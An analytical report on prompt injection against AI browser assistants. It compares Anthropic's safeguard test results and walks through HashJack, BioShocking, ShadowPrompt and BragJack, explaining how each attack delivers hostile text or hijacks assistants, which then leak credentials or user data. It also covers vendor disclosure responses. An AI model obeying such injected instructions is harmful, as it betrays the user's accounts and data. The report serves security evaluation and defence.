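Anthropic's first figures, from August 2025, came from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate was 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them, so the safeguards stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic has since replaced both the models and the safeguards, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

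In the November test, an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The rates below are shares of the attacks that each model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
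| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's attack success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which eliminated 5% of successful attacks. The improved safeguards eliminated about 82%. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 eliminated 42%. In this test, the better filter mattered more than the better model, and the older Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was much safer than Opus 4.5 without any.

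The original safeguards did surprisingly badly in November. Anthropic's safeguards had halved the success rate in August, but its launch configuration stopped only 5% to 22% of otherwise successful attacks in November, depending on the model. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison. One plausible explanation is that the November attacker, with 100 attempts and a stock of proven techniques, found more attacks that the old classifiers had not been trained to recognise. The improved safeguards could fail in the same way against techniques that Anthropic did not have in November.

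### The figures from 2026

For its 2026 system cards, Anthropic tested the models in Claude Cowork, which now supplies the side panel of Claude in Chrome. Professional red teamers supplied the attacks. Software inside each test environment checked whether the attack succeeded, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model would always encounter the attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, repeats the test with a somewhat different set of environments.

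The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. "With safeguards" means the improved safeguards in the November 2025 row and auto mode in the 2026 rows. All the 2026 figures are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting.

| Date | Attacker | Attempts | Unit of the rate | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
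| Aug 2025 | Prepared test cases | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Cases | Research preview | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Nov 2025 | Automated, combining known techniques | 100 per environment | Attempts | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Jul 2026 | Red teamers' attacks | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Attempts | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Jul 2026 | Same | Same | Attempts | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Jul 2026 | Same | Same | Attempts | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
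| Jul 2026 | Same | Same | Attempts | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Sep 2026 | Red teamers' attacks, developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Attempts | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Sep 2026 | Same | Same | Attempts | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Sep 2026 | Same | Same | Attempts | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Sep 2026 | Same | Same | Attempts | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

Only rows with the same date can be compared directly. Opus 4.5 at 8.0% was not necessarily more resistant than Opus 4.8 at 31.5%, because they faced different attackers. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both did better in the September 2026 test than in the July one, which suggests that the later set was easier for them. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5.1's September figure would therefore make Fable 5.1 look more resistant, although Opus 5 did slightly better in the September test.

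Comparisons within a test are more useful. In July, auto mode reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a single success in about 1,290 attempts. The rate for Mythos 5, which was almost as easy to hijack without safeguards, fell to zero. Auto mode almost eliminated the large differences between the models.

These tables cover only missed attacks. Anthropic does not publish a false-positive rate with them, or the share of ordinary browsing tasks that the agent still completes with auto mode on. A filter that blocked every action would also score 0%. Auto mode is obviously far better than that, since people use it for real work, but readers can't tell from these figures how much it interferes with that work.

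### Two layers, measured together

Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so the "without safeguards" column describes a setup no customer uses. People who use the product without auto mode have some protection, but less than the last column shows. The browser tables do not separate the effect of the probes from the effect of the check on outgoing actions.

Anthropic does report the effect of the probes alone in tests of other kinds of agent. These tests use Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which practises on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. The probes made little difference when the agent operated a computer through its screen, but attack success rates were already so low that there was little room to reduce them. The rate fell from 2.50% to 1.93% for Fable 5 and stayed at 0.18% for Opus 5.

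The probes had more attacks to stop in coding tasks, where Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes and 18.21% with them, so the probes cut the success rate by about four fifths. For Sonnet 5, they cut it by less than a fifth, from 19.47% to 15.76%.

This difference matters for Anthropic's argument that an attack has to defeat the layers independently. Sonnet 5 resisted most of the attacks that hijacked Opus 5, but most of those that beat it apparently got past the probes too. If the probes had missed only one fifth of them, as they did with Opus 5, Sonnet 5's rate would have dropped to about 4%. The probes may work less well with Sonnet 5 for some technical reason, or the attacks that fool a careful model may be the ones that look most like legitimate instructions, which would make them hard for a classifier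 to detect as well.

The check on outgoing actions may be more independent, because it examines what the agent is about to do rather than how a page is worded. It is probably a large part of the reason for the zeros in the browser tests. Testing the browser agent with the probes on and the action check off would settle this.

### When one filter weakens another

Fable 5.1 has other classifiers, which look for requests that could help with hacking or biological weapons. When one flags a request, an older model takes over. Anthropic first included these handovers in its browser results in the September test, where they accounted for most of the failures.

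Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Opus 4.8 carried out the attacker's instruction in 20 of those 29. It had taken over in 11% of attempts, or about 121, so roughly 17% of the attempts it handled succeeded. Opus 5 took over in another 5% of attempts, and one of those succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled the remaining 920 or so itself, and 8 succeeded, a rate below 1%.

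So a filter against one kind of misuse passed some sessions to Opus 4.8, which was worse at resisting another kind of attack. The comparison may slightly overstate the difference between the models, because the sessions Opus 4.8 received may have contained harder attacks. But the coding tests had the same problem on a larger scale, and with the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

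With auto mode on, only one attack worked in the September browser test. It succeeded against Fable 5, again after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

### Fifty attempts at 1.4%

A success rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1.4%, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.986, and 50 attempts all fail with probability 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.49. The chance of at least one success is therefore

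**1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51**

or about 51%. After 100 attempts it would be 76%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because some attacks suit a particular page and task, while others would fail there no matter how often the attacker repeated them. If 98 of 100 scenarios are completely safe and each attempt in the other two works 70% of the time, the average success rate is again 1.4%. But an attacker who makes 50 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario has only a 2% chance of success, because the attempts can work only if that scenario is one of the two weak ones. An attacker who knows which ones are weak has a 91% chance of success within two attempts.

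Anthropic's results look more like this second case. The cards give the number of scenarios in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded, which can be compared with the number expected if the attempts were independent.

| Model and test, without safeguards | Success rate by attempt | Scenarios expected if attempts were independent | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
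| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 125 of 129 | 71 |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 |

Opus 5 resisted all ten attempts in 118 scenarios, but more than 40% of attempts succeeded in the other 11. This pattern is useful to a vendor, because a few specific weaknesses are easier to work on than a small chance of failure everywhere. The average is a poor measure of the risk to someone whose everyday task resembles one of the 11.

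An older result shows the same pattern over many more attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, whereas just 20 independent attempts at the 17.8% rate would almost always include a success. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so in a few scenarios all 200 attempts probably failed.

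Uneven difficulty makes the simple formula too pessimistic, but it can also underestimate the risk when attackers adapt, because their fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to work than their first. The formula also doesn't account for reuse of a successful attack. Thousands of users run the same model behind the same classifiers, so an email that hijacks one assistant has a fair chance of hijacking many others that read it.

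### Did Opus 5 solve the problem?

After Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, The Decoder suggested in a headline that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection, citing an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic more modestly called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Opus 5 reached zero successful attacks only with auto mode on. Without it, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also reached zero with auto mode in the same test, although attacks on Mythos 5 without it had succeeded in nearly 30% of attempts. If anything solved the problem, this result suggests it was auto mode. Cherny's claim doesn't hold for browsing either, because Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5 in both browser tests. The claim fits Gray Swan's separate benchmark better, where Opus 5 had the lowest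 attack success rate of the models Anthropic compared in July.

A test of this size also can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. A browser assistant visits so many pages that even a rate this low could leave serious gaps.

The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. Anthropic described the July browser test as adaptive. In the September card, it said it generated the attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models. The July attacks were probably developed in a similar way. This may be one reason Opus 4.8, the next model after 4.7, did so badly, and it would make the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 look larger than it was. In such a test, nobody studies Opus 5 with auto mode on and revises the attack until it works.

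Both cards warn that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In the September card, for example, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks, but the stronger version reached 90.93% against the same model on the same 40 scenarios. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. The success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark also rose, though by much less. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 in July and a 4.8% chance in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The handovers to older models probably don't explain the rise, because Anthropic found that they did not make attacks on this benchmark more successful.

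Anthropic considers the stronger Shade test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, since the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the assistant, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but they are less convincing as reassurance about browsers, because anyone with a paid plan can practise on their own copy of Claude in Chrome, as Zenity's researchers did with Comet. Sonnet 5 had the best result without safeguards in both of Anthropic's browser tests, yet the adaptive attacker in the *BrowseSafe++* tests beat it on about 31% of tasks. Those tests did not include Anthropic's product safeguards, so they don't measure how auto mode would have done.

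Attacks on the live product would provide better evidence. Earlier cards reported results from a bug bounty in which participants attacked Anthropic's latest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when the July card came out. Until an adaptive attacker has seriously tested the browser agent with auto mode on, it is reasonable to conclude only that Anthropic's safeguards stop nearly all of the attacks it has collected, which is a large improvement on November 2025 but far from a solution.

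Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some situations. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has also improved considerably. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5.1 figures no longer describe its strongest public model. A more resistant model only partly addresses flaws like ShadowPrompt, where the weakness was in which web pages the extension trusted.

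## One report, many vendors: HashJack and BioShocking

The security records of Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare because researchers mostly used different attacks on each company's product. Two attacks allow a closer comparison. Cato Networks, a network security company, reported one to Google, Microsoft and Perplexity in the summer of 2025, and LayerX reported the other to six vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. Some vendors fixed the problem, one called it intended behaviour, and three never replied.

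### HashJack: instructions in the web address

HashJack hides instructions in the fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign. Websites use fragments mainly to jump to a section of a page, and the browser handles them without sending them to the server. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, found that some assistants passed the whole address, including the fragment, to the model along with the user's question. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to a genuine page, such as a bank's, without altering the bank's site.

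The bank can't find the attack in its server logs, and a filter that inspects network traffic to the site can't detect it either. Cato sells such filters, but against this attack it promotes them only for blocking later effects, such as phishing pages. The attack works only if the user opens the link and then asks the assistant a question.

HashJack could make Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome give false financial news, a wrong medicine dose or a link to a fake sign-in page while the user was looking at a site they trusted. Comet, the only one that could act by itself in these tests, also sent user data to a simulated attacker's address. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches. Both measures made the fake links less dangerous but did not stop the false text.

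The same attacks failed against Claude in Chrome and Atlas. Simonovich explains in Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* that Claude in Chrome has no direct access to the fragment. The failed attack is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's model or classifiers would have resisted the instructions. He doesn't explain why the attacks failed against Atlas.

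### Microsoft fixed it, Google called it intended

Cato's page includes a dated record of each vendor's response:

| Vendor and product | Reported | First response | Outcome by November 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Comet | July 30, 2025 | Report closed as "Not Applicable" on August 19 | Final fix on November 18, after 111 days |
| Microsoft, Copilot in Edge | August 20, 2025 | Acknowledged the same day, confirmed on September 12 | Fix reported on October 27, after 68 days |
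| Google, Gemini in Chrome | August 23, 2025 | Reproduced on August 25, but not treated as a vulnerability | Marked "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on October 3 |

Perplexity's delay came more from how it handled the report than from the difficulty of the repair. Cato could not reach the company and opened a case with Bugcrowd, which closed it five days later because it could not identify a security impact. Bugcrowd reopened the case after Cato supplied more scenarios, but nothing else happened until October 10. Perplexity then acknowledged that it had mishandled the report, and the case received the highest severity rating.

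Microsoft told Cato that it had fully resolved the issue and looked for similar variants. In its record, Cato doesn't explain how either company's fix works or list any retest of the final versions.

Google's reasons are known mainly through Simonovich. He told Help Net Security that Google does not treat misleading or even harmful answers as security vulnerabilities, and that it described HashJack as social engineering. Google accepted only one minor bug, in which Gemini sometimes failed to turn a link into a search. Google did not respond to a request for comment from Hurley (2025) for *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL*.

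The explanation does match a rule Google published. According to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*, Google does not count a strange or wrong answer from Chrome's AI as a security issue, but it does count an injection that makes the AI take an action the user didn't request or reveal information it shouldn't. By this rule, the attack on Comet was a vulnerability and the attack on Gemini was not. The rule also explains how Parker could call indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers two weeks after Cato published.

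Microsoft's response is a more useful comparison because Copilot, like Gemini, could not act by itself in Cato's tests, and the effects on the two were nearly the same. Edge even had the confirmation request to protect users from bad links. Microsoft fixed the problem anyway, so a difference in severity can't explain why Microsoft and Google disagreed about what a vendor should fix.

Google has a reasonable argument that assistants give wrong answers for many reasons and that a security team can't treat each one as a vulnerability. Simonovich also concedes that widespread exploitation is unlikely because the attack takes several steps. But in this case an attacker chose the wrong answers, and Google's own software delivered the attacker's text to the model.

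Chrome's older rules for misleading displays suggest a middle position. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, classifies a deceptive display as a security bug if it would lead a reasonably careful user to make a wrong security decision. Persuading someone to open an unexpected link is not enough. This rule concerns the ordinary browser interface, but a fake sign-in link in the browser's own side panel, next to a real bank page, comes close to meeting it. Google could have accepted that scenario as a security bug and still rejected the false stock news.

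The fix also looks simple. F5's *HashJack Attack Targets AI Browsers and Agentic AI Systems* recommends removing the fragment before the address reaches the model, which takes about one line of code. Some web applications use the fragment to record which view the user has open, so the assistant would lose that information, but it could usually still read the page. Fragments can also contain sign-in tokens, which the model doesn't need. Google could have made this change without calling HashJack a vulnerability.

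F5 advises companies to turn off Gemini in Chrome because Google declined to fix the problem. That seems excessive for an attack that needs this much cooperation from the user. Cato's page still lists the issue as unresolved, but that status dates from November 2025, and Cato has not published a test of the newer versions of Gemini in Chrome that can act on their own. HashJack would count as a security bug under Google's rule if it caused one of those versions to take an unwanted action.

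### BioShocking: theft as part of a game

HashJack depends on getting a particular piece of text to the model, while BioShocking, which LayerX published in June 2026, exploits how the model interprets an ordinary web page. LayerX built a page as a puzzle game that rewarded plainly wrong answers, and the user asked the assistant to win. After the assistant accepted the game's odd rules, the last task sent it to another site to copy some text and hand it over.

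The text was a set of login credentials. LayerX describes a controlled test with a plain-text file, and *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) adds that the file was in a mock version of an employer's code repository. All six assistants disclosed the credentials, and none identified this as a violation of its safety rules.

Malwarebytes' *BioShocking* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of prompt injection and goal manipulation, in which the page changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The attack is hard to catch with a filter that compares each action with the user's request, because the user did ask the assistant to win the game and the attacker decided what winning required. A good filter might still flag the use of an employer's credentials, which games don't normally need, but it would have to judge the action by its likely consequences as well as by its fit with the request.

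LayerX doesn't report how many times it ran the test, which makes "all six" hard to interpret. If it tried the finished page once on each product, and the attack's success rate was the same for all of them, that rate was probably high. At a 60% rate, all six attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). But if LayerX repeated or adjusted the test until each assistant failed, the rate could be much lower.

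LayerX also claims more than it demonstrated. It writes that an attacker could make an AI browser execute any instruction, including changing passwords and installing malware, but its test only involved copying planted text. The password claim is plausible for Comet, since Zenity's researchers had made Comet change a 1Password account's password. LayerX provides no evidence of this for the other five products.

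LayerX sells browser security and has a commercial interest in alarming results. In February 2026 it launched a product to protect companies that use AI browsers, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Launches Agentic Browser Protection Solution* (2026). Its head of product marketing later discussed the attack in Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*, a few weeks after Akamai, a larger security company, completed its purchase of LayerX. This is a reason to be careful with the broader claims and with LayerX's account of how the vendors behaved, but not to doubt the basic result, because other researchers have hijacked several of the same assistants by other means.

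### LayerX's record of the vendors

| Vendor | Product | Submitted | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comet | October 20, 2025 | Closed / ignored |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
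| Anthropic | Claude in Chrome | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

Malwarebytes says that all six vendors received the report in October, but according to LayerX's dates, Anthropic had roughly five months before publication, about three months less than the others.

No vendor appears to have published its own account or announced a later fix. Mascellino (2026) contacted the vendors individually for *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, but the article contains no replies. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* also relies on LayerX's record.

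If LayerX ran the test correctly, "Patch failed" in its table is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's patch is incomplete, because one successful attack is enough to show that. The patch may still have made the attack less likely to work. "Fixed" is weaker evidence because a model can respond differently each time. If OpenAI's fix had reduced the attack's success rate to 20%, the attack would still have had an 80% chance of failing in a single retest. LayerX doesn't say how many retests it ran or when.

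The products have also changed. In August 2026, OpenAI shut down Atlas, the only browser that LayerX listed as fixed. If OpenAI fixed the problem by retraining the model, its Chrome extension may have inherited the improvement, but a change to Atlas's own code might not have carried over. *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* (Wright, 2026) reported that Anthropic added a browser to Claude Cowork that same month and that people no longer need the Chrome extension for many routine tasks. Anthropic's newer safeguards stopped nearly every attack in its own tests, but the company has not reported whether those tests included anything like LayerX's game.

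Perplexity closed LayerX's report, even though LayerX had submitted it only ten days after Perplexity admitted mishandling Cato's. LayerX doesn't say whether it challenged the decision, as Cato had, so the reason for the closure is unclear. Perplexity may have considered the attack harmless, or it may have given the report as little attention as it first gave Cato's.

### A flaw, a limitation or the user's risk

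Vendors can most easily accept a report as a flaw when they can identify the code that needs changing. They can do this with HashJack because the browser gives the model text it doesn't need. In BioShocking, the browser opened the pages correctly and the assistant used access the user had given it, so the failure was in the model's judgement. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* traces that failure to the single stream of text the model receives, a weakness no vendor has fully fixed.

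The user's credentials are stolen even if the vendor might reasonably call the cause a limitation of the model. The vendor also controls more than the model. It decided that a task could begin on an unknown game site and continue in a signed-in work account without asking the user.

For the same reason, BioShocking is hard to treat as mainly the user's risk. The user did open the page and ask the assistant to play, and vendors warn people about agent mode. LayerX sensibly advises users to decide which accounts the assistant can reach and to revoke access afterwards. But a user looking at a puzzle has no particular reason to expect the assistant to open their employer's code.

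Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, add a practical reason for disagreement. Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme partly because they usually affect only the user's own session and because it is hard to tell when two of them are duplicates, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. The first reason doesn't apply to BioShocking, because an outsider steals from the user, but duplicates would still be a problem, since a reporter could change the game's story and ask for another reward.

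How a vendor classifies a finding also affects what users learn about it. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described working attacks that stole data from AI browsers, but did not name the products because the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Users of those browsers could not tell from the post whether they were at risk or whether a later update had helped. Cato's and LayerX's tables are incomplete, but customers can at least use them to ask a named company about a specific problem.

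### Why one fix may not cover the next story

Removing the fragment stops every version of HashJack that relies on it, however the instructions are worded, because the model never receives the text. The fix is narrow, since attackers can still put instructions in other parts of an address or on the page itself. But it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and developers can check it with an ordinary software test.

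A fix for BioShocking that relies on training or a classifier is different, because repeating LayerX's original test can't show how broadly the fix works. A model trained to refuse LayerX's game may learn that a fictional setting doesn't make a real action harmless, or it may learn only to distrust puzzles with strange rules. It would pass the test in either case. Malwarebytes says only that OpenAI's fix blocks the proof of concept.

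To find out how far such a fix extends, a tester would have to write stories that the vendor had not used in training, all leading to the same harmful action, and run each one many times. The tester would also have to run harmless games and stories to check that the assistant could still take part in them. LayerX, OpenAI and Anthropic published no such test for this attack.

Fixes that rely on the model's behaviour can also weaken when the vendor replaces the model. Joey Melo, who researches prompt injection, told Hurley's publication that new versions bring new vulnerabilities. A vendor therefore needs to test each new model against old attacks, including those it has already marked as fixed. A rule in the browser's code is easier to preserve, but Zenity's two bypasses of Comet's file block show that it can have gaps too.

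### Confirmations, context checks and narrower access

LayerX first recommends that the assistant ask the user before it reads data from a signed-in account. It argues that a short question about copying data from GitHub would have stopped the attack. This is probably right, because most people would find the question odd in the middle of a game. But this rule would be tiresome in normal use, since many tasks people give an agent involve their accounts. A narrower rule could require confirmation when a task moves from an unfamiliar site to a signed-in one, or when the assistant is about to send data from one site to another. Ordinary code should trigger the question, because the game may already have led the model to treat the action as harmless.

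LayerX's second recommendation, and its weakest, is for agents to notice when a page contradicts reality or contains a claim that the usual rules don't apply. This would be another classifier for fictional framing, and it would have trouble with harmless games. It also relies on the agent noticing the manipulation after the page has influenced it. A separate model that receives only the proposed action, like the one Google uses, would be less exposed.

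LayerX's third recommendation is to limit what the agent can reach during a task, with restrictive defaults. This would have worked well against BioShocking, because an agent limited to the game's site could not have opened the repository, even if it treated the story as true. Trail of Bits makes a related proposal to extend the same-origin policy to AI agents.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven agentic browsers and found that their rules for what the agent could do with web content differed a good deal. Four gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work.

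The limit is hard to choose. A puzzle needs one site, but planning a holiday may involve a search engine, several booking sites and the user's calendar, and it may not be clear which ones are needed until the agent has started. If users have to approve every addition, they may stop reading the requests, and if the model approves them, an attacker can try to trick it into adding a site. As Parker explained, Google has described a version for Chrome that restricts which sites the agent can read from or act on.

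Restricting the assistant to approved sites also doesn't stop an attack that stays within one of them, as the resignation letter attack did in Atlas. LayerX's three remedies would do little against the wrong medicine dose in HashJack, which can harm the user even if the assistant doesn't open an account or send anything.

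## Attacks through browser extensions and trusted pages

Most attacks on AI browser assistants have to get hostile text past a filter and then get the model to follow it. A flaw in the ordinary software around the model can let an attacker skip both steps. If that software delivers the attacker's text as a message from the user, the model will usually follow it. Anthropic's classifiers are little help because they scan untrusted content, and this text arrives as the user's own. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request doesn't help either, because the attacker wrote what appears to be the user's request.

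The model can still refuse an attacker's request, as it refuses some requests from real users. But it is unlikely to refuse to forward an email or open a document, because people ask their assistants to do those things every day.

### ShadowPrompt: too many trusted addresses

Koi Security, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, told Anthropic on December 26, 2025 that any website could send prompts to Claude in Chrome as if the user had typed them. Koi published the flaw in March 2026 under the name ShadowPrompt, and its researcher Oren Yomtov told The Hacker News (2026) that the user only had to visit the page.

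Claude in Chrome could receive prompts from web pages, a feature Anthropic had built for an introductory demo. It accepted them from any address under claude.ai, which is safe only if all the code at those addresses is trustworthy. One of those addresses hosted a captcha made by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the captcha was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let outsiders run their own code in it. A hostile website could load the old captcha out of sight, run code inside it and send a prompt from there, which the extension accepted because it came from a claude.ai address.

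In Koi's demonstration, a website used this flaw to gain lasting access to the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts. The attacker could only give Claude instructions, and Claude might refuse some of them, so Koi slightly overstates the risk when it writes that an attacker "completely controls your browser". Access to someone's email is still serious, and Koi said the extension had over 3 million users.

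Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day and fixed the extension 20 days after the report, on January 15, 2026. The new version accepts prompts only from the exact address of Claude's main site. Koi tested it three days later and found that it rejected messages from anywhere else.

Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because the captcha flaw still exposed people with older versions of the extension. According to Koi's timeline, Arkose Labs did not receive a report until February 3, 39 days after Anthropic did. Arkose confirmed the flaw the next day and fixed it on February 19 by making the old captcha unavailable. Koi retested everything on February 24 and found no remaining problem. It advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later of the extension.

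Either repair would have stopped this attack. Anthropic's also covers future flaws at its other addresses, and Arkose's protected people who had not updated. Anthropic was right to reopen the report, but an earlier message to Arkose could have made those people safe from this attack weeks sooner.

### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Unit 42 reported a different trust flaw to Google on October 23, 2025. An extension with basic permissions could run its own code in Chrome's Gemini panel, with the panel's privileges, as soon as the user opened it. The extension could then turn on the camera and microphone without asking, read files on the computer, take screenshots of other tabs and show a fake sign-in page inside the panel.

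The panel displays the same Gemini web app that opens in an ordinary tab. In a tab, Chrome deliberately lets extensions change the app, just as it lets ad blockers change other pages, and this gives the extensions no special powers. In the panel, Chrome gives the app access to files, the camera and the screen to help with complex tasks. Chrome also let extensions change the app there, so any extension that changed it gained the same access.

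The extension's code used the panel's powers directly and did not have to fool Gemini, so training the model to recognise hostile instructions would have made no difference.

Google reproduced the attack and released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published its findings. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a browser that it says prevents such attacks, but Google's fix is good evidence that the problem was real.

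### A patch with a clear test

Both flaws were in rules that a programmer could find and rewrite. The Claude extension accepted messages from too many addresses, and Chrome allowed changes in the panel that it should have allowed only in a tab. Fixing these rules does not require recognising hostile wording, and neither does removing the URL fragment to stop HashJack.

This also makes the repair easy to test. Koi could send a prompt from an address that should no longer work and see whether the extension rejected it. Ordinary code normally gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can read the rule to see that it also excludes addresses nobody has tried. Customers can therefore tell from the version number whether a copy of the extension has the repair, and a company can search its computers for versions older than 1.0.41.

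OpenAI had no such rule to correct after Zenity's August 2026 attack on ChatGPT Atlas. According to SecurityWeek, a single comment planted in a discussion on X could redirect the agent across the user's signed-in accounts. Zenity attributed this to the product's design rather than to a traditional software bug. Atlas was meant to read the page and give its text to the model. OpenAI could retrain the model, but customers could infer from a new version number only that the attack was probably less likely to succeed.

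Conventional patches fail too, as Comet's twice-bypassed file block shows, but developers can add each missed case to the rule and to their tests.

### BragJack: one extension, five assistants

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security demonstrated BragJack, an attack in which one extension could hijack the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Gal Weizman, the researcher behind BragJack, had publicly described the Chrome vulnerability, CVE-2026-0628, in March, and he then applied the same idea to the other four products.

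According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), all five assistants have one part that runs in the browser, where it can view pages and carry out actions, and another that runs on the vendor's servers and chooses those actions. The browser part accepts commands from a single trusted web page belonging to the vendor.

Browsers don't let extensions send commands to that part directly, but they let extensions change web pages. BragJack inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed permissions to change pages and to change network traffic. Ad blockers commonly use both, so the permissions would not have looked suspicious to someone installing it.

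| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty paid | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | $7,000 | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, early January 2026 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | $7,000 | Unclear |
| Copilot in Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2, 2026 |
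| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 | Unclear |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 | Unclear |

Microsoft's fix is listed under CVE-2026-55945. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE number and rest on Forever Security's account. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) reported that Google and Microsoft had issued patches, but for the other three vendors it mentioned only bounties. The headline of *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026), an article on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜, likewise named only Chrome and Edge as fixed.

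A bounty is decent evidence that the vendor accepted the finding, but it doesn't prove that the vendor fixed the product. Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic may have fixed theirs without announcing it. Their users have no published version number to check for the fix, and having one is among the main advantages of a conventional patch.

Perplexity's payment is still notable because the company had closed LayerX's report of BioShocking. According to the researchers, BragJack affected Comet most severely because Perplexity had given its agent broad powers.

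### Approval buttons an extension can press

Forever Security calls its technique "prompt forcing". The attacker controls the channel the user would type into, rather than planting instructions in a page, and can also read the model's answers. If the model doesn't proceed right away, the attacker can reply as the user and tell it to go ahead.

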